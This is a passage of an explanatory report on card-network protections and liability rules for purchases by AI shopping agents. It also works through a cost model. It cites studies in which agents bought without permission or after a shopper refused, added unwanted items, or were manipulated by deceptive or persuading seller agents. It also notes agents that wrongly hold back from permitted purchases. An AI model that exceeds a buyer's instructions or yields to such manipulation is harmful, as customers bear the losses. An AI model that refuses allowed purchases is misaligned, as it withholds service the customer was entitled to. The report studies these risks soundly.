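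The best configuration in this test, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, succeeded in 61.2 percent of tasks, but an issuer would probably not have to pay for all of the other 38.8 percent. Besides meeting the product requirements, an agent had to find the best combination of coupons and explain its purchase clearly and accurately. GPT-5.5 met all the product requirements in 83.8 percent of tasks, so it bought something unsuitable in about 16 percent. When the customer gave an approximate budget, the researchers also failed agents for spending too little, which few Card Members would complain about.

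Agents also struggle when customers change their minds. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a September study of conversations between shoppers and agents, found that agents performed best when shoppers clearly asked for a single item and worse when they changed a condition or rejected a suggestion. General-purpose models scored 1.08 on average for individual replies but only 0.80 for whole sessions. The Card Member's request for running shoes is clear, but asking for a different color halfway through could make the task harder.

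Some agents buy too much. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download, with 100 shopping trials each. Qwen3.5-35B achieved the shopper's goal most often, but its carts were less accurate than those of some other models, which suggests it added unwanted items. Adding the $9 socks to the shoe order would be this kind of mistake.

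Many mistakes begin when an agent assumes something it could have checked. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 failed runs by GPT-5, an older model. In 27 of them, the agent claimed a product had a feature without confirming it on the product page, usually because the product's title suggested it. For example, an agent might report that shoes are black because their name is "midnight." *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined failed runs by Claude 4 Sonnet, another older model. Nearly 80 percent of the model's errors at the moment of purchase involved buying without confirming the details or after the shopper had said no. Both papers' figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents fail.

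### Choosing badly within the limits

Shimizu and colleagues also told the models that an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste. The models bought it anyway in 89 percent of cases. The shopper's instruction didn't mention taste, so they broke no explicit rule.

The protection probably wouldn't cover such a purchase unless the purchase intent recorded what she disliked. It also isn't clear that the agent made a mistake. The researchers asked fifteen people to imagine being the shopper and say what they would let the agent do. For the poor matches, they would have refused the purchase in 24 percent of their answers, made the agent ask first in 47 percent, and let it buy automatically in 29 percent.

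An earlier study, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying* (2025), put agents in a mock online shop and varied its details at random to learn what influenced their choices. This can show that an agent responds to something irrelevant, but it can't produce an error rate, because nobody has defined the right product. A claims handler would also lack a standard for judging the purchase if a customer said only that her agent should have bought better shoes.

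The instruction a customer gives also affects whether she can return a bad purchase. When Shimizu and colleagues used their most cautious instruction, agents held back from buying clothes on final sale in 92 percent of cases and from booking nonrefundable hotel rooms in 81 percent. When the instruction was simply to buy the best match, those figures fell to 17 and 10 percent. This should concern an issuer that covers agents' mistakes, because the customers who supervise their agents least may also end up with the purchases that are hardest to undo.

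### Falling for a dishonest seller

The best recent test of how agents handle deceptive sellers is *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which used real payments but simulated sellers. It gave twelve models the same 80 tasks of buying small amounts of financial data with a digital currency. In 26 of the tasks, the main challenge was a seller's trick, such as charging twice for the same data or quoting more than the listed price.

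Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. But across all twelve models, 119 of 960 runs, or 12 percent, included at least one such error, and nine models fell for a trick at least once. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases.

The differences within a single company's range were just as large. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 of the tasks with dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine. (The authors work for BlockRun, which operates the service that connected the agents to the models.)

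A developer might choose a weaker model because it costs less to run. On a separate set of research questions in the same benchmark, computing costs averaged $2.20 per question for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1.5 cents for GPT-6 Luna. American Express therefore has good reason to ask which model an agent uses and to check again if the developer changes it.

Whether the protection covers a deception depends on what the agent ends up buying:

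- **A second charge for the same shoes** deviates from a purchase intent that allows one purchase. A single-use payment token should also block it.
- **An inflated price** doesn't deviate if it stays under the limit. If Shop A lists the shoes at $120 and charges the agent $140, the Card Member probably can't claim for agent error, though she may have a complaint against the shop.
- **A false description** belongs in the ordinary dispute process if the shop promised black shoes and sent navy ones.
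- **A trick that makes the agent buy something else** produces a clear deviation, but American Express might treat it as fraud, as it does when someone takes over an agent.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses, partly to study how vulnerable shopping agents are to manipulation and bias. The risk could grow as more sellers use agents, because those agents can try different ways of persuading the buyer's agent and keep the ones that work.

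An agent that refused every purchase would never buy the wrong thing, but it would be useless. Manifund's *delegated ai payment safety benchmark*, a funding proposal, would therefore pair each trap with a legitimate purchase that looks similar. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, the models least likely to buy without permission were also the most likely to hold back from purchases people would have allowed. American Express would have no claim to pay when an agent wrongly refuses to buy, though it would lose the merchant fee.

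### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

None of these results shows how often registered agents' purchases will go wrong. Researchers choose difficult tasks because easy ones don't distinguish between models. About a third of the payment tasks centered on a dishonest seller, whereas the Card Member named two shops she presumably trusts. Many of the models tested are also out of date, including GPT-5.5, which was used in the JD.com test.

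American Express also plans to check agents before registering them, and its payment tokens would block some mistakes that count as failures in laboratory tests. In ChatGPT Wallet, the customer approves each cart. Most of the experiments tested agents without that approval, so their error rates could be much higher than those in the first live purchases.

Other differences could make agents buy the wrong thing more often in real use than in tests. *EComAgentBench* (2026) used scripted shoppers and a single marketplace, with most products in or near electronics, and warns that its results don't estimate performance across online shopping. Real customers contradict themselves, and real shops have confusing pages and run out of stock. Shimizu and colleagues gave their agents a tidy summary of each product and caution against reading their results as real-world rates.

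Even a perfect score on one of these tests would leave the true failure rate uncertain, because the tests have so few tasks. A model that passes 79 of 80 tasks has failed 1.25 percent of them, but Chen and colleagues put its true pass rate anywhere between 93 and 100 percent. That range matters to an issuer, which would pay seven times as much in claims at a 7 percent failure rate as at 1 percent.

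### A simple cost model

The cost of the protection, for each dollar that agents charge to eligible cards, is roughly:

**p(1 − r)q(1 + k)**

The letters stand for:

- **p**, the share of agents' spending that goes on purchases with a covered error
- **r**, the share of that spending that customers get back by returning the goods
- **q**, the share of the remainder that customers claim and American Express accepts
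- **k**, the extra charges American Express refunds, as a share of the accepted claims

Suppose p is 2 percent, r is 70 percent, q is 80 percent and k is 5 percent. These values are invented. If agents spent $1 million, $20,000 of it would go on mistaken purchases. Returns would recover $14,000, leaving $6,000. American Express would accept claims for $4,800 of that and add $240 for other charges. It would pay $5,040 in total, or about 0.5 percent of the spending.

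In the model, p is the share of dollars spent on wrong purchases, while most experiments report the share of tasks an agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent makes 90 purchases of $50 and books 10 flights at $450 each, and gets two of the 100 orders wrong. Then p is 1.1 percent if both mistakes are $50 purchases and 10 percent if both are flights. An agent that makes few errors could therefore still be expensive to cover if those errors are on its larger purchases.

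The formula also leaves out postage on successful returns, which the terms appear to cover. In the earlier example, the Card Member paid $12 to return $140 shoes. If all the returned purchases had similar costs and customers successfully claimed the postage on 80 percent of them, the total would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent of spending. Many people wouldn't bother to claim $12, so the increase would probably be smaller. The model also omits the cost of investigating claims, which could easily exceed the refund when the claim is only for postage.

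### Comparing the cost with the merchant fee

American Express's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter shows $10.163 billion in merchant fees, which the company calls discount revenue, on $455.8 billion of spending. The fees averaged about 2.23 percent of spending.

On the $140 shoes, the fee would be $3.12 and the expected cost of the protection would be 71 cents, or about 23 percent of the fee. After paying for rewards, customer service and everything else, American Express had pretax income that quarter of only 0.89 percent of spending, even including what it earned from interest and annual card fees.

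Issuers already cover losses from unpaid bills, so those losses offer another comparison. In the same quarter, American Express wrote off $1.207 billion in card balances, after recoveries, or 0.26 percent of spending. With the invented values, agents' mistakes would cost nearly twice as much per dollar spent as unpaid bills.

The total cost would still be small at first. 24/7 Wall St.'s *American Express Q3 2026* (2026) puts spending on the company's cards at $454 billion in the third quarter. If agents had handled 1 percent of that spending, all on eligible cards, the protection would have cost about $23 million. Agents almost certainly handled far less than 1 percent, and the spending total includes foreign cards that the protection would exclude.

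The model gives a rough test of Gebb's argument that the protection will bring more spending to the network. American Express would pay for mistakes on all covered purchases by agents, but it would gain extra merchant fees only on spending that wouldn't otherwise have gone on its cards. About 23 percent of agents' spending would have to be new for a fee of 2.23 percent to cover a cost of 0.5 percent. The share would have to be larger to cover rewards on the new spending as well. If Card Members mostly used agents to buy things they would have bought with the same card anyway, the protection would lose money.

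### What changes the cost most

The table shows the cost as a percentage of agents' spending for different values of p and r, with q fixed at 80 percent and k at 5 percent.

| Spending on covered errors (p) | 90% recovered through returns | 70% recovered | 40% recovered | None recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 0.17% | 0.50% | 1.01% | 1.68% |
| 5% | 0.42% | 1.26% | 2.52% | 4.20% |

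The cost of coverage is proportional to p, so halving an agent's mistakes halves the cost. The cost also doubles if customers recover 40 percent of the money through returns instead of 70 percent. If 5 percent of spending goes to errors and customers recover 40 percent of that money, the protection would cost more than the whole merchant fee.

The other two values have less effect on the base cost of 0.50 percent. It would rise to 0.63 percent if American Express accepted claims for all the remaining losses, or to 0.58 percent if the extra charges were 20 percent instead of 5 percent.

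These results suggest that the cost of the protection will depend heavily on what agents buy. Shops take back most shoes, but a nonrefundable flight on the wrong date may be a total loss. At the same error rate, covering such flights would cost ten times as much per dollar spent as covering goods for which returns recover 90 percent of the money. American Express wants agents to use its travel services, where the protection may be most expensive.

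The developer could reduce p by adding a second check before each purchase. Shimizu and colleagues tested a check in which a separate, cheaper model looked for evidence that the product met the shopper's main concern and asked her to confirm if it found none. With the most permissive instruction, it stopped every purchase that lacked this evidence and asked for about a quarter as many confirmations as asking every time would. Because the researchers wrote the product descriptions to make the evidence clearly present or absent, the check would probably do worse on a real shop's website.

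Giving agents more freedom could worsen both p and r. Suppose that when customers approve every cart, 1 percent of spending goes on covered errors and returns recover 85 percent of that money. The protection would cost 0.13 percent of spending. If customers stopped checking, and errors rose to 4 percent while returns recovered only half the money, it would cost 1.68 percent, about thirteen times as much.

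Losses in a single week could also be far above average, because thousands of customers may use the same agent and an update could make it misread shoe sizes for all of them at once. If it ordered 20,000 pairs at $140 before anyone noticed, customers would have spent $2.8 million on the wrong shoes. At the invented rates for returns and claims, American Express would owe about $706,000. It would have good reason to suspend the agent when the first complaints arrived, but with two-day delivery, the agent could keep ordering the wrong size for two days before a customer opened a box.

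## The first live use: American Express cards in ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, the only product that uses the ACE kit so far, avoids much of this risk by having the customer approve every purchase. OpenAI launched it on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay for things online. Gebb said American Express wanted to "learn together from this early phase," Newsroom America reported.

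At launch, the wallet was open to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers who were at least 18 and had an eligible US-issued card. This group is a small part of ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports nearly 100 million paying users, or fewer than one in ten.

OpenAI launched an earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from it. By March it had introduced a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's product work on payments, told CNBC that the wallet was the next step for people who had found something they wanted to buy.

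### How a purchase works

Suppose the Card Member asks a dot for the black running shoes. The purchase would go like this:

1. **Adding the card.** She adds her American Express card to the wallet. She only has to do this once.
2. **Shopping.** The dot searches the two shops, picks a pair and prepares the order.
3. **Review.** She sees the items, the total and the card that will pay.
4. **Approval.** She approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what she authorized.
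5. **Token.** American Express provides a payment token for the order.
6. **Charge.** Shop A charges the token, and the $140 appears on her usual bill.

She is buying from Shop A, not from OpenAI. The shop still sets the price, delivers the shoes and handles any return.

The security check may not prove that the Card Member approved the order, because phones can store more than one person's fingerprint. If a teenager's fingerprint unlocks his mother's phone, he might be able to approve his own purchase unless the wallet has another check.

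In a release carried by Targeted News Service, American Express announced on 2 December that the wallet was reaching more of its Card Members. The new users are US ChatGPT Plus subscribers with access to dots. Apetrei describes the timing as just before the holiday shopping period, although Cyber Monday had been two days earlier.

The wallet accepts US consumer and small business cards that American Express issues itself. It seems to exclude cards that other banks issue on the American Express network, as Agent Purchase Protection would. American Express therefore wouldn't need another bank's agreement to start covering agents' mistakes on purchases made with its cards through the wallet.

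### Approval comes after the shopping

In the design American Express presented in April, the Card Member confirms her conditions first, and the agent can then buy without asking her again. In ChatGPT Wallet, the dot shops first and she approves the result, so the agent doesn't yet buy anything alone.

This makes the wallet a poor fit for one of Gebb's examples. He told This Week in Fintech about a Card Member who wants to buy a flight when the price drops below a certain level. If a dot finds the fare at 3 a.m. and she approves it at 7, the fare may be gone. The delay matters much less for running shoes, unless she approves the request too late for delivery by Friday.

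In return, she can catch the wrong color or size before she pays, and her refusals could be useful to American Express. If customers rejected 4 percent of carts because the dot had chosen the wrong item, the company would have a real error rate before it promised to refund anyone. The rate would be imperfect, because some people reject a correct cart after changing their minds and others approve a wrong one without reading it. It would still be better evidence about live purchases than a laboratory test. OpenAI would have to share it, and neither company has said that this will happen.

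According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits they set, instead of always asking them at the time. The plan includes biometric checks and clear records of authorization. That would be close to the April design, but OpenAI hasn't given a date.

### Which ACE services are in use

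American Express calls the wallet an ACE integration but doesn't say which of the kit's five services it uses. Some can be inferred from what the customer sees.

| Service | What the customer sees | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Registration | Nothing | Probably, but unconfirmed |
| Account Enablement | She adds her card once | Apparently |
| Intent Intelligence | Her approval creates a record | Unclear |
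| Payment Credentials | A token replaces her card number | Apparently |
| Cart Context | She reviews the items and the total | Unclear |

Neither American Express nor OpenAI appears to have said that dots are registered agents, though it would be odd if American Express's first partner had skipped registration. A customer's future cover would depend on that registration.

The record of her approval resembles a purchase intent but may not be one, because it describes a finished cart, while a purchase intent in the October framework sets conditions for the agent to follow. American Express presumably receives some evidence of her approval, since it runs its own checks on wallet purchases. That evidence might be the full record or only a message that she passed the security check.

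It is also unclear whether American Express can see the cart details that the customer sees, such as the color of the black shoes. OpenAI had to design one purchase process for three card networks, which may be why the customer sees so little of American Express's own system.

### Only the card's existing protections

Neither American Express nor OpenAI appears to have said that Agent Purchase Protection applies in ChatGPT Wallet, though the wallet would be an obvious place to introduce it. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to preserve "existing card rewards and protections for eligible disputes" and gave a defective item as its example. That is a complaint about the seller, which cardholders could already make before they used agents.

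American Express's statements also suggest this. In its 6 October press release, the company wrote that it "intends to protect" eligible Card Members and merchants from charges related to registered agents' errors. Apetrei's December report also mentions only the protections that already come with the card.

Neither company has said that the new protection doesn't apply, but that doesn't mean a customer is covered. If she approves navy shoes by mistake, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

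### Shops that keep agents out

A dot with a valid token can still fail to buy the shoes if the shop's website blocks it. Many websites use security software to keep out bots, and OpenAI warns that some may block its agents by mistake. Fraud systems may also decline a legitimate order or cancel it later. A cancellation could be worse for the Card Member than an immediate refusal, because if Shop A cancels on Thursday evening, it may be too late to get shoes from Shop B by Friday.

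OpenAI has published a Commerce Partner Playbook to help businesses avoid this. It covers letting ChatGPT's agents through firewalls, uploading product information and setting up business profiles in ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is also working with the fraud-screening companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with the payment companies Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe. Forter, Adyen and Stripe are also on American Express's list of supporters.

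None of this will help when a business blocks agents on purpose. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and it acted against Meta's Muse agent almost as soon as Muse started shopping there. Two days before the wallet's launch, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets. Steele reports that United's policy also restricts agents that come through travel agencies and aggregators.

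The United policy is awkward for American Express, which wants to bring its own travel service to AI platforms. An agent that can't book with United directly may not be able to get around the ban by using a travel website. Delta, Expedia Group and Hilton support the ACE kit, but an agent that can't book flights on United, one of the largest US airlines, will miss some of the best ones.

A card network can do little about such bans, because a shop that agrees to take American Express cards doesn't thereby agree to let software use its website. Better identification of agents could help shops that fear fraud, since they could admit known agents and keep out the rest. But it won't persuade a retailer that wants customers to browse its own pages, see its advertisements and perhaps buy something extra.

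### JPMorgan Chase blocks agents, then negotiates

Banks can also block agents. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. He cited security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). PYMNTS reported that by 13 November, the day ChatGPT Wallet launched, the bank was also blocking purchases by agents that held a customer's card number.

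Chase might not apply its block on purchases to a Chase card in ChatGPT Wallet, because the card would pay with a token and the customer wouldn't have to give the agent her card number. It is unclear whether Chase cards count as eligible.

JPMorgan Chase doesn't seem to object to agents' purchases in principle. On 7 December, The Information reported that the bank was in talks with leading technology companies to let their agents use Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). Like JPMorgan, American Express wants agents to use a route it controls. It is blocking agents that log in with a customer's password while letting approved ones pay with tokens.

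The block may have given American Express a temporary advantage. Someone with cards from both American Express and JPMorgan Chase could find that her agent can pay only with the American Express card, and she might then keep using that card. The advantage will shrink if JPMorgan Chase reaches agreements with the AI companies.

Card companies also have a reason to care which card an agent uses by default. PYMNTS's research arm found that 52 percent of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent arranges a $300 purchase. ChatGPT Wallet shows users the selected card before they approve a purchase. When OpenAI lets people delegate whole purchases, many will probably choose a card once and forget about it.

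### What consumers and merchants told American Express

The best available figures on demand come from research that American Express published in October with its playbook for merchants. It commissioned the research from Teneo, an advisory firm, so the figures come from a company that wants to help merchants prepare for agents. Teneo surveyed 2,005 US adults and 502 US business leaders. The 55 percent figure below is from the same research, as reported in *American Express unveils playbook for AI-led shopping* (Bacudo, 2026).

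| Group | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Have used an AI agent for at least one activity in the purchase journey | 55% |
| Consumers | Are likely to use agents to research the best price | 66% |
| Consumers | Are likely to use agents for a recommendation in the next 12 months | 61% |
| Consumers | Would feel comfortable letting an agent buy everyday, low-cost items | 52% |
| Consumers | Would feel comfortable with an agent buying high-value items | 15% |
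| Businesses | See agents' shopping as an opportunity | 83% |
| Businesses | Find it hard to keep up with the pace of AI innovation | 64% |
| Businesses | Expect a moderate or significant impact in the next year | 62% |
| Businesses | Are actively experimenting with agentic commerce or implementing it | 41% |
| Businesses | Expect to need at least moderate support from payment providers and partners | 86% |

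An "activity in the purchase journey" can be as simple as asking for advice on running shoes, so the first figure doesn't mean that 55 percent of Americans have let an agent buy something. The question about comfort is closer to what the ACE kit is for, but people may have answered it without ever having tried such a purchase.

The drop from 52 to 15 percent is the most interesting result for American Express. People are most reluctant to use an agent for purchases such as electronics and appliances, where a mistake would cost them most. This fits the company's argument that customers need protection before they will trust agents. However, the published figures don't show whether a promised refund would change anyone's mind. Some people may enjoy choosing a television, and others may not want to spend a week returning one, even for a full refund.

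The merchants' answers also call for some caution, because the survey covered only business leaders who make decisions about payments or online sales at companies that accept online or mobile payments. They don't represent all American businesses. Teneo found them through an online panel between 10 and 18 August, and even a random sample of 502 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The 41 percent who are "experimenting with or implementing" these tools could include both companies that have run one test and companies that take orders from agents every day.

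The 86 percent figure particularly suits American Express, which is one of the payment providers that would supply the support. The company's free playbook has five chapters so far, including one on getting AI systems to find and recommend a business and another on handling AI-assisted purchases. It is also setting up a pilot council of merchants to advise it. The council could be more informative than the survey if its members include businesses that have chosen to block agents.

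### No figures on actual purchases

Neither OpenAI nor American Express appears to have published the number or value of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet. In April, when American Express had processed only thousands of agent payments in tests, Fortune (2026) described adoption of agent shopping as "relatively limited." The wallet has since given many more people a way to try agent shopping, but the number of people with access doesn't show how many have used it.

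Constantin reports that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of purchases for now, so its revenue won't indicate how many people make. American Express earns its usual merchant fee on each purchase. At the average rate of 2.23 percent, even a million purchases of $140 would bring in only about $3.1 million, too little to notice in a quarter with more than $10 billion in merchant fees.

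## How Visa, Mastercard and shared standards handle the same problem

A ChatGPT Wallet user can pay for the running shoes with an American Express, Mastercard or Visa card. Each network has its own system for purchases by AI agents, but much of the technology is similar. The networks differ more in what happens to the customer's money if the shoes turn out to be the wrong color.

Mastercard's system is called Agent Pay, and Visa's is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Two other projects don't belong to a single network, and neither moves money itself. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules that any payment company can adopt, and EMVCo has drafted a framework for sharing customers' instructions.

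### Identifying the agent

Card networks sort online charges into those a cardholder makes and those a merchant makes later with her permission, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that an agent's purchase fits neither group. The customer may be asleep when it happens and may never have dealt with the merchant before.

Agents also tend to fail 3-D Secure, a common check in which the issuer compares up to 150 pieces of data, such as the customer's device and location, with what it expects. An agent running in a data center looks suspicious, so the issuer sends a code to the customer's phone. The agent can't receive the code, so the purchase fails.

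Visa, Mastercard and American Express approve agents in advance. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes all three networks as reviewing an agent's security before certifying it and keeping lists of agents they trust. American Express hadn't published its list by mid-October. All three also build on Web Bot Auth, so a shop can check the same type of signature whichever network approved the agent.

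According to Visa's developer documentation, developers must go through a test system and a certification system, with Visa's approval at each stage, before they can handle live purchases. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe how shops can recognize an approved agent. According to FBT Gibbons, the agent presents three signed items: one shows that Visa has approved it, another links it to the customer's existing profile, and the third protects the payment details from tampering. The profile link could be useful to both the shop and the customer, since the shop could recognize a regular customer even when her software makes the purchase.

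### Recording the customer's instructions in AP2

AP2 splits the customer's permission into two signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies handling the payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an order for the black shoes would work like this if the customer didn't want to approve the final cart:

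1. **Conditions.** The agent turns her request into a list of conditions and shows it to her.
2. **Approval.** She approves the list on a screen that ordinary software controls. AP2 doesn't let an AI model run this screen, because it treats the agent as a possible attacker.
3. **Open mandates.** Her signed conditions become "open" mandates. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
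4. **Cart.** The agent chooses a pair at Shop A, and the shop signs the cart.
5. **Closed mandates.** The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact cart and presents them with the open ones.
6. **Checks.** The shop compares the cart with her shopping conditions, while the company supplying the payment token checks the payment conditions.

The last step is the most important difference from American Express's design. AP2 makes the shop responsible for the comparison, and the shop should know, for example, whether the shoes it lists as "midnight" are navy. American Express wants to receive the cart and make the comparison itself, but merchants don't have to send it.

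The shop also wants the sale, so it may not check carefully for reasons to refuse. AP2 requires the comparison to follow fixed rules, without an AI model's judgment. Developers can add new types of conditions, but they have to specify exactly how a computer should evaluate each one, which is hard for color names.

According to AP2's protocol overview, a shop that can't tell whether it has what the customer wants can require her to come back and confirm. This would catch more mistakes, but it would interrupt someone who had hoped to leave the shopping to her agent.

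AP2 also has a rule against duplicate orders. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection. If Shop A's website freezes, the agent has to wait for a rejection before it tries Shop B. The rule is less reassuring if the agent is faulty, because it relies on the agent to comply.

### How Mastercard proves what she approved

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a way to prove what a customer authorized. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it on 5 March and said that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the following months. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), uses a chain of three signed records when the agent shops alone:

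| Record | Who signs it | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company that supplies her card credential | Links her card to a secret key on her device | About a year |
| Instructions | The customer, with the key on her device | Sets the limits and names the agent's key | 1 to 30 days |
| Purchase | The agent, with its own key | Gives the final payment details to the network and the final cart to the shop | About 5 minutes |

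Each record contains the information needed to check the signature on the next, so the network can trace an order for shoes back to the customer. A criminal who wrote his own instructions couldn't sign them with the key on the customer's phone.

The agent's purchase record has two parts, so the shop doesn't need the network's copy of the payment details and the network doesn't need the whole cart. Both parts include the same hash, a short value computed from the cart that would change if the cart changed. An agent therefore couldn't show a shop an order for a phone while telling the network it was paying for shoes.

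If the customer approves the final cart herself, as in ChatGPT Wallet, the agent doesn't need to sign a purchase record. It only passes on her approval, which expires after about 15 minutes.

The cryptography wouldn't stop an agent from buying navy shoes instead of black ones. Under the specification, software can enforce limits on the amount and the merchant, but a product's color, size and brand are treated as "informational context." The customer could prove that she had asked for black, but the payment would still go through. She would have more protection if she had already chosen a particular product, because her instructions can include a list of allowed items.

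Verifiable Intent does handle privacy well. It can hide parts of a signed record from companies that don't need them, without invalidating the signature. For example, a shoe shop might need to know that the customer wants a wide fit, while her card network only needs to know how much she will pay. American Express protects privacy by asking agents to leave unrelated personal details out of the purchase summary.

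Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the move keeps AP2 from depending on one company's platform. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, sees the two as complementary because AP2 defines the customer's permission and Verifiable Intent proves it.

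### Keeping track after she signs

A signature shows what the customer agreed to on Monday. It doesn't show how much of her budget the agent has spent since then.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* uses the example of someone who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Suppose the agent has spent $250 at three shops and places a $70 order at a fourth, which would put it $20 over her budget. Her permission is genuine and hasn't expired, and the fourth shop has no reason to know about the other orders.

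EMVCo's draft framework would handle this through "Intent Services," a shared system where companies involved in a payment could register, look up and update a customer's instructions. EMVCo (2026) presents the system as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. The framework also covers what happens after a purchase, which could matter for returns. If a customer sends back $40 of groceries, the system could restore $40 to the agent's budget.

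American Express can already count the charges against a purchase intent when they are all on its own card. But if a customer let her agent choose between an American Express card and a Visa card, neither network would see all her spending. A shared record could solve that problem if both networks and the agent's company used it.

EMVCo published the draft on 1 September and accepted comments until the end of the month. PYMNTS reported on 2 October that EMVCo was still developing the framework, and nobody has to adopt it. The draft leaves agent identification for possible later work. Six card networks, including American Express, own EMVCo, but they could take years to agree on specifications and put them into use.

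### Limiting the payment

Visa and Mastercard both use tokens much like American Express's. Mastercard issues Agentic Tokens that tie an agent to an individual user. Visa issues credentials for a particular instruction, and its *Security and Trust* describes tokens that only a specific agent can use. Visa also marks agents' purchases with separate identifiers, so banks can judge them differently from purchases people make themselves.

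AP2 relies on other companies to supply the token, but its *Payment Mandate* lets the customer set rules for them to enforce. She can restrict the merchants, payment methods, amount and total budget, and set conditions for reusing the permission.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol is stricter because it limits a token to one merchant and the total of one cart, so an agent couldn't add the $9 socks afterward. AP2 offers similar protection because each closed Payment Mandate applies to one signed cart.

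### Who pays for the navy shoes?

Visa has the clearest rule. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), the 24 October edition of Visa's rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April, four days after American Express announced its protection.

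Another rule in the same edition requires the agent to buy only what fits the cardholder's criteria. An agent that orders navy shoes for a cardholder who asked for black would break that rule, but she would still be responsible for the purchase. Visa can remove the agent's provider from its program, which might protect other customers but wouldn't get her $140 back.

Visa's responsibility rule is not necessarily final. Visa's rules are mainly contracts with banks and payment companies, so they can't take away a cardholder's rights under Regulation Z. The cardholder's bank could also choose to refund her.

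Visa hasn't created a separate dispute procedure for agents either. If she admits that her agent placed the order but complains about the result, Chargeflow expects the merchant to lose unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and her instructions. The navy shoes match only the listing, so she might win the dispute even though Visa's rules make her responsible for what the agent did. Chargeflow notes that Visa doesn't explain how banks should apply that rule in a particular case.

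In an early interview with PYMNTS, *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, Visa's Rubail Birwadker described a customer who asks for a blue bag and gets a black one. He wondered how the dispute process would handle this and what would count as good evidence. Visa's consultants have also written that purchases with nobody present need new liability rules.

Visa's rules may not require the records needed to resolve a dispute over a misunderstood request. They require an order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days, but a confirmation for navy shoes, for example, wouldn't show how the agent interpreted the request or why it chose those shoes. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* argues that such a dispute also needs evidence of both.

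Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Fourez promises an audit trail that will help settle disputes "quickly and fairly," but he doesn't say who would pay.

Mastercard hadn't answered the question by October. Umoh's *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you* gives the example of an agent that stays within budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, emphasized knowing which agent is buying and what it may buy, and bringing people "back into the loop" so they can refuse. This is good advice for preventing the mistake, but it doesn't help someone who already has the wrong ticket.

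AP2 aims to supply evidence but leaves others to resolve disputes. Its overview lists agents' errors, and who is accountable for them, among the problems that existing payment systems can't handle. Because AP2 works with different payment methods, the value of its evidence depends partly on how the customer paid. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. Because x402 has no chargebacks, a customer who can prove she asked for black shoes might still have no practical way to get her money back.

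She may still have a claim against the company behind the agent. Goodwin notes that following a network's rules will probably protect that company from the network's fines, but doesn't prevent customers from suing it.

### Was American Express first?

American Express seems to have been the first major payment company to promise refunds for agents' mistakes. The strongest evidence is that Mastercard, a competitor with no obvious reason to favor American Express, calls Agent Purchase Protection "an industry-first commitment" in its guide for merchants. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* lists several agent programs from early 2026 and mentions a commitment to cover erroneous purchases only for American Express. Chargeflow's November comparison also identifies no other program that covers agents' errors.

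These accounts can't rule out an earlier promise from a small bank or wallet. But the best-known alternatives offer something different:

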